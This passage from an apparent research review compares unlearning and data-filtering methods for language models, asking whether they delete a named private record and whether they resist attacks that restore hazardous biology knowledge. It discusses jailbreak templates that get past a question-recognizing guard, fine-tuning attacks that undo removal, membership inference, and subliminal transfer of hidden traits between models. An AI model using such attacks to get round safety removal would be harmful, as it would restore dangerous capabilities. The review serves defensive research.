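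TOFU's test does detect a cruder kind of suppression. Turani and colleagues kept the part of GUARD-IT that recognizes forbidden questions but replaced the redirection with an instruction to refuse. With the 1-billion-weight model and two authors to forget, forget quality dropped from 0.77 to 0.003, because the instruction hardly changed the model's probabilities for the true answers. A system can therefore score well on the test by changing these probabilities, and GUARD-IT does this without removing anything.

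Other results show how narrow the pass on TOFU was. When the smaller model had to forget ten authors, forget quality fell to 0.0014, well below the threshold. Four of five membership attacks gave an AUC of about 0.25, so an attacker who reversed the ranking would reach about 0.75. On MUSE's news articles, GUARD-IT was close to the retrained model at continuing passages (19.9 against 20.8) but far below it on questions about their content (0.7 against 33.1). A model that never trained on those articles can still answer many of the questions from other sources, and GUARD-IT suppressed those answers too. A safety team might welcome the extra suppression, but it counts as an error when the standard is equivalence to a retrained model.

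The system also depends on recognizing the question. It recognized 86 per cent of TOFU's forbidden questions when testers asked them directly and 74 per cent when they put them in seven well-known jailbreak templates. The remaining questions went to the unmodified model. The templates were fixed in advance, so these figures don't show how well the system would withstand an attacker who searched for wordings it misses, for example with Rybak and colleagues' automated search. Each wording the attacker found would give access to everything the original model knows.

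The WMDP score is even less conclusive, because it covers cybersecurity but not biology and comes from direct questions, while the jailbreak and membership tests concern TOFU. Relearning tests would be pointless against anyone who can reach the weights, but they could be useful for a closed model with a fine-tuning service. The stored activations come from the model before a customer's training, and they may no longer point in the right direction afterwards.

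The two benchmarks also used different models, each with its own stored activations. A provider who had promised the woman a deletion and the safety team a harmless model would have to do both in one system. The tests on TOFU and WMDP don't show whether the redirections used for one would interfere with those used for the other.

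## Methods that might pass both kinds of test

GUARD-IT does well on both TOFU and WMDP but leaves the original weights in place. To pass both kinds of test without leaving the unwanted knowledge in the weights, a method has to control what gets into them. A developer can filter the data before training, copy an unlearned model's behaviour into new weights, or train a model in parts and remove some of those parts.

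### Filtering before training

A developer who leaves a document out of the training data never has to undo its influence. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of filtering as a defence for open-weight models. They wanted models that lack the biology covered by WMDP, so they trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each.

The filter used key terms, such as "pathogen", that a language model had listed from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. The strong version removed every document containing two or more of those terms, which was 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 per cent of those in a final training phase with more specialised text. In a weaker version, a small classifier checked the documents flagged in the final phase and restored those it classified as harmless, so that phase lost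 only 4.96 per cent. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the compute needed for training.

A model can score 46 per cent on WMDP's four-option biology questions by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25 per cent from guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on that test, and they lost no measurable ability on unrelated subjects.

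The researchers then attacked the models by training them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens from the forget set. They report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's activations on hazardous text. Training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not teach the filtered models the biology they were missing.

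Ten thousand steps is not a high barrier. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics chips, and O'Brien and colleagues expect attackers to have more trouble finding good training text than paying for computation. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than 200,000 dollars to make. The step count depends on the attack and the pass mark. The filtered model that Rosati and colleagues attacked lasted only 126 steps at their highest learning rate.

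Filtering failed when the attacker supplied the information. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to write 1,000 questions that should be hard for non-experts but trivial for anyone who had the abstract of the relevant paper. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well, as expected from the argument about ununlearning. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the abstract.

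Three studies from 2026 trained models of different sizes to measure how the effect changes with scale. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They tested filtering individual tokens as well as whole documents, since a harmless article may contain one unwanted passage. At the largest size, a model trained on unfiltered data needed only 1/7,000 of the compute to predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model did, and about 1/30 to match the document-filtered model. Both gaps widened as the models grew.

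In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues found the same trend in models of up to 5 billion weights. They suspect that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, so they lose little when a subject is filtered out. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trend in models of up to 3 billion weights that were trained on protein sequences instead of words, with viral proteins filtered out.

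Filtering had a smaller advantage over unlearning in Rathi and Radford's experiments than in *Deep Ignorance*. An attacker needed 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU to bring their largest models up to the unfiltered model's level on medical text, and 13 times as many after the most thorough token filtering. The experiments used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous abilities because models of this size are too weak to be tested for those abilities.

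Besides filtering out text on a subject, a developer can train the model to suppress its knowledge of that subject. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical text out of the corpus and interleaved ordinary training with gradient ascent to suppress medical knowledge. For a model with 1 billion weights, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as many medical tokens to match an unfiltered model as when the developer had only filtered the corpus.

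### What a filter's records prove to a data owner

If the filter caught every copy of the woman's post, the filtered model is a retrained reference, and she would not need a membership test or a certificate. A post about a rare illness could easily contain two terms from a biology blocklist, so the developer might have deleted it by accident.

The blocklist is a fixed rule, so an auditor who has the list and the post can determine whether the filter removed the post. The auditor must still take the developer's word that it trained only on the filtered corpus, or demand some proof of training.

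Such an audit is harder to conduct in public when the removed documents cover hazardous subjects. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but withheld their filtered pretraining data as a precaution. A public list of the removed documents would help someone who wants to build a virus find useful material, and it would expose any personal posts caught by the same filter. The developer could publish only the documents' hashes, but then anyone with a copy of the woman's post could check whether it was on the list. Showing the list to an auditor in confidence seems better.

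Token filtering doesn't delete her post. In one version, the filtered words stay in the model's input as context for the words that follow, and training skips only the error on the filtered words. Her diagnosis could then still affect the weights. In the other version, a placeholder replaces the filtered words, so the model doesn't train on the diagnosis but still trains on her name, her age and the rest of the post. This might keep her illness private, but the result doesn't match a model trained without the post. Gradient ascent during pretraining is worse for her, because if the text it suppresses includes her post, the developer has trained on the post.

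A missed copy affects the two claims differently, and a single one is enough to make the deletion claim false. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* can catch 98 per cent of hazardous documents, although only 44 per cent of the documents it flags at that setting are hazardous. If a filter had a 98 per cent chance of catching each altered copy of the woman's post, independently of the others, its chance of catching every copy would be 0.98^10, or about 82 per cent, for ten copies and about 36 per cent for fifty.

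One surviving virology paper among thousands matters much less to the safety team, but it may matter a good deal if a small share of the papers survive. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from scattered phrases in English documents. They found that filtering is very sensitive to labelling mistakes, and suggest that developers compensate by also removing borderline text. This suits a hazardous subject, but would do little for a woman whose surviving copy is in a patients' forum under an unrelated heading.

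Filtering may also slightly reduce other people's privacy. O'Brien and colleagues kept the total amount of training constant, so the filtered models read some of the remaining documents more than once, and repetition makes a text easier to detect.

### Unlearning followed by distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to copy the predictions of another, the teacher. Lee and colleagues showed that a model can match a reference model's predictions and still relearn Korean quickly. They found that distillation into new weights largely solves this problem.

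They first unlearned the original model by an ordinary method, such as RMU or MaxEnt. MaxEnt makes the model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible. They then trained a student with random weights to copy this teacher's predictions. The students relearned Korean, or multiplication and division, much more slowly than their teachers, and sometimes almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. However, the students' resistance to relearning depended on the quality of the teacher. In arithmetic, the RMU teacher had 62 per cent accuracy on the retained operations and 6.8 per cent on the forgotten ones, compared with 80 and 1.3 per cent for the MaxEnt teacher. The RMU student was also easier to retrain than the MaxEnt student.

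Training a student from random weights takes a lot of compute. Lee and colleagues therefore propose UNDO (unlearn, noise, distil on outputs), in which the student starts as a damaged copy of the teacher:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × teacher's weights + α × β × N.

N is random noise like that used to start a new model, and β sets its strength. α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the student moves from the teacher. If α and β are both 1, the student starts from scratch. In one comparison, α was 0.6 and β was 0.1. A weight of 0.5 with a noise value of 0.2 then becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212, so most of the damage comes from shrinking the weight. The student copies the teacher until it regains 95 per cent of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or until it has gone through the training data once.

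Raising α made the unlearning harder to reverse but required more compute. At the strongest settings, UNDO matched retraining on perfectly filtered data in resistance to relearning, and used 60 to 80 per cent of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data. These results come from the Korean and arithmetic tasks, where the models were small and the unwanted ability was easy to define.

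The evidence on WMDP is weaker. Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about 2 billion weights, and set α to 0.25 and β to 0. UNDO slowed relearning in biology and cybersecurity across seven kinds of attack, but it lowered the MMLU score by an average of 4.88 per cent, and some other defences offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues blame the short distillation, which used an amount of text equal to 0.015 per cent of the original corpus. A developer with the full corpus might do better but would need much more computation.

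UNDO does not guarantee deletion. The text used for distillation normally comes from the original corpus, so the student may train on the woman's post unless the developer removes it. Even then, the student learns from a teacher that trained on the post.

The damaged copy gives information another route from the teacher to the student. With α at 0.25 and β at 0, every weight in the student starts at three-quarters of its value in the teacher. Dividing by 0.75 recovers the teacher exactly, so this step removes no information, and any removal has to happen during distillation. With β above 0, the noise hides some information, much as it does in noisy fine-tuning. But Lee and colleagues choose the noise to damage the model, not to mask a calculated distance from a retrained reference, so it doesn't provide a value for ε.

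### What a student can learn about its teacher's data

Lee and colleagues judge UNDO by relearning attacks, which don't measure the influence of a single record. Research on ordinary distillation gives some idea of what a membership test might find. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (2023), Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues trained teacher image classifiers on pictures from CIFAR-10, then trained students on the teachers' predictions for other pictures. They attacked the students with a version of LiRA that repeats the whole distillation for every shadow model.

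The students leaked less than the teachers on average. But for many of the teachers' pictures, the attack worked nearly as well on a student that had never seen them as on the teacher. For one of these, a photograph of a red parrot, predictions for ten other pictures were enough to tell with 73 per cent accuracy whether the teacher had trained on it. Only two of the ten showed birds, but most of the others had similar red colouring. Training on the parrot had changed how the teacher responded to red things in general, and the student learned those responses.

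Jagielski and colleagues note that no attack on a student can beat the best attack on its teacher, because the student learns about the teacher's data only from the teacher. For the same reason, a certificate of unlearning for the teacher would also cover the student, provided the developer kept the post out of the distillation text. The teachers in UNDO have no such certificate.

Studies of other data suggest the same. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) finds that a student can learn records the teacher memorized, even when the student's own training data excludes them. Cui, Zhang and Pei (2025), in *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation*, compared 12 pairs of teachers and distilled language models. Attacks were about equally accurate on both overall, but the students protected training records less well. Cui and colleagues count all of the teacher's training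 data as the student's too, so their figures can't isolate what reached the student through the teacher. They also take their non-members from later texts, so the figures may partly reflect the difference between old and new writing.

A simple loss test could miss such leaks. In *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026), a student learns from the teacher's predictions on text the student writes, while the teacher can consult private records. The student's loss on a fixed answer often didn't reveal those records, but fresh text from the student did when the researchers compared its probabilities with those from models trained without the record. UNDO's teacher doesn't consult private records during distillation, so the result is mainly a warning about how to test the student.

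Abilities can also pass from teacher to student through unrelated text, an effect called subliminal learning. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) taught a language model to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, a task it could not have met before. A second copy of the same base model then learned from the teacher's probabilities on word lists and everyday instructions, after the researchers had removed all digits and words related to the task. The student's predictions accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92 per cent for the teacher's and 27 per cent for a simple linear formula. The student accounted for none of the variation when it learned from the words the teacher chose instead of its probabilities, but UNDO uses probabilities.

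The amount of hidden information that passes from a teacher model to a student seems to depend on how closely the two are related. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), students picked up a teacher's preference for an animal from lists of numbers. When both came from the same model, the median gain among the successful runs was 35.3 percentage points, compared with 0.8 when they had started from different random weights and been trained on their data in a different order. A student with new weights should therefore pick up less hidden information than UNDO's lightly damaged copy.

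That is an inference, because the teachers in these experiments had not unlearned anything. Lee and colleagues' own students did not pick up most of the Korean, which suggests that unlearning the teacher first makes a large difference. But a student could lack a whole language and still respond slightly differently because of one blog post. Finding out would require a membership test that compares such students with students whose teachers never trained on the post.

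### Models with removable parts

A developer can also let the model train on certain data but confine what it learns to a part of the model that is easy to remove. SISA does this for individual records by training a separate model on each shard of the data. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does it inside a single network, using masks that control which weights each text can change.

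Shilov and colleagues refined this into selective gradient masking. During training, text labelled as unwanted can change only a small reserved set of weights. Those weights are switched off when the model trains on text labelled as harmless, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Unlabelled text can change all the weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

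Their first experiment used a model with 64 million weights and children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, carried no label. After the cut, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. Shilov and colleagues call the ratio of the second number to the first leakage, and here it is about 0.007. It stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40 per cent of the Spanish was unlabelled. Plain filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage is probably low here because, once the reserved weights specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes them too.

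They then removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. An attacker needed 350 steps of further training to restore it, compared with 50 after RMU. The attacker also needed 350 steps after filtering that removed biology and all the neighbouring subjects, and 325 after filtering that removed biology alone. Masking was about as robust as filtering and preserved more of the neighbouring subjects than the stricter filter did, but it used the training compute 5 or 6 per cent less efficiently.

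Roland and colleagues' method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a separate module for each subject, so that one model can serve virologists with the virology module on and everyone else with it off. They tested it on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Its results were close to those of filtering in models of 50 million to 5 billion weights, and better when half of the training data had no labels. In that case, with the modules off, the model predicted text on the removed subjects only as well as an ordinary model does after 60 per cent of its training, compared with 85 per cent for filtering. The relearning test used only about half a million tokens per subject, which Roland and colleagues describe as a limited adversary.

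Low leakage is useful to the safety team, but it doesn't support a deletion claim. A ratio of 0.007 is an average over millions of tokens, so it sets no limit on the influence of one unusual post. The training procedures also let data reach the rest of the network even when every label is right. In the Spanish experiment, Spanish text updated the shared numbers that represent each word. The reserved weights were also switched on for most of the English text, so what the network learned from English depended partly on what those weights had learned from Spanish. In GRAM's tests on real subjects, a batch of virology text had a 50 per cent chance of updating the shared core as well as its own module.

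One of Roland and colleagues' comparison methods allows exact deletion. They trained a base model on general text only, froze it, and trained an adapter for each hazardous subject. Removing the virology adapter leaves a model that was never trained on the virology data. This method matched filtering and GRAM when the labels were complete. With half the labels missing, it did no better than filtering, and it got worse when several adapters were on at once.

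The adapters would help the woman only if the developer had assigned her post to one of them, and most personal posts are part of the general web text. A developer could in principle give every website its own part of the model. An earlier design, DEMix, has one expert network for each domain. Roland and colleagues found that it does badly when some domains have little data, because each expert has to learn basic language separately. GRAM still separated subjects when the researchers divided a collection of children's stories among 20 modules, but a web corpus has far more than 20 sources, and a single blog is much too small to train an expert.

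All these methods require training from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to already trained models of up to 35 billion weights. These are mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. The paper's method, REX, copies the experts that the model uses more for hazardous text than for general text. It then trains only the copies on hazardous text and only the originals on general text, and removes the copies. Some hazardous knowledge remains in the originals, so Jin and colleagues finish by applying RMU lightly.

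On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the WMDP biology score fell from 83.2 to 32.4 per cent. After fine-tuning on 250 million tokens, it rose to 42.8 per cent, while the score of a model unlearned only with RMU rose from 44.1 to 78.3. This was ordinary fine-tuning that did not aim to restore the biology. In Jin and colleagues' procedure, the developer also fine-tunes with the extra experts attached and removes them afterwards. The finished model has no extra experts to absorb what it relearns, so a direct attack by someone who downloads it might be much more effective.

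REX does not help with deletion. The original model was trained on all the data, and REX freezes the attention layers and word representations while it moves the hazardous knowledge, so whatever the woman's post contributed to those parts remains.

### One method or two

Document filtering and separate adapters are the only candidates here that could satisfy both the woman and the safety team, because the weights in use were never trained on the data. That is a good argument for using a single method for both. A developer who regularly trains new models from scratch could search the corpus once, remove documents on the hazardous subject and every post that people have asked it to delete, and keep one set of records. An auditor would find that easier to follow than a series of repairs to a finished model.

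The woman will probably write in after training, so a filter can't help her until the next model. Her request also needs a different search from the one used for a hazardous subject, where the developer filters broadly and accepts mistakes. The developer has to find every copy of one text, which requires searching for her name and her phrases instead of using a biology blocklist.

Improving a model's result on one test can also worsen its result on the other. Circuit breaking helped the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resist questions that came with the answer supplied, but it requires training on hazardous documents. If the author of one of those documents had asked for its deletion, this training would restore the document's influence on the model.

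It seems best to filter for both purposes at once but make separate claims about deletion and resistance to attack. The developer could remove both sets of documents before training, then suppress the model's remaining knowledge of the hazardous subject using text that nobody has asked the developer to delete. The developer would tell the woman which copies of her post it found and left out, and tell the safety team which attacks the model withstood and for how long. The statement to the safety team would still be true if a missed copy of the post turned up later.

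The table compares the candidates. The deletion column is inferred from how each method works, and the last two columns contain measurements unless otherwise noted. "Untested" means the studies' main experiments don't include the test.

| Method | Removes a named record's influence | Membership test | Further training | Answer supplied in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | Yes, if the filter caught every copy | Untested | Resisted up to 10,000 steps, with 6.9 billion weights | Failed |
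| Token filtering (Rathi and Radford) | No; the rest of the document stays | Untested | Up to 13 times as many tokens as RMU, with 1.8 billion weights | Untested |
| Filtering plus gradient ascent (Glarou and Jaggi) | No, if the suppressed text includes the record | Untested | More than 20 times as many tokens as filtering alone, with 1 billion weights | Untested |
| Distillation into new weights (Lee and colleagues) | Not guaranteed; the teacher trained on the record | Untested after unlearning; ordinary students leaked | Sometimes close to filtering, on Korean and arithmetic | Untested |
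| UNDO (Lee and colleagues) | Not guaranteed; the student also starts from the teacher's weights | Untested | Matched filtering on Korean and arithmetic; slower relearning on WMDP, with 2 billion weights | Untested |
| Selective gradient masking (Shilov and colleagues) | No; some influence reaches the other weights | Untested | 350 steps, against 50 for RMU, with 254 million weights | Untested; Shilov and colleagues expect it to fail |
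| GRAM (Roland and colleagues) | No; hazardous text also updates the core | Untested | Close to filtering after about 0.5 million tokens, with up to 5 billion weights | Untested |
| Adapters on a frozen base (Roland and colleagues) | Yes, if only the removed adapter trained on the record | Untested | Close to filtering after about 0.5 million tokens, with up to 5 billion weights | Untested |
| REX (Jin and colleagues) | No; the original model trained on the record | Untested | Ordinary fine-tuning only: 32.4 to 42.8 per cent on WMDP biology, with 35 billion weights | Untested |
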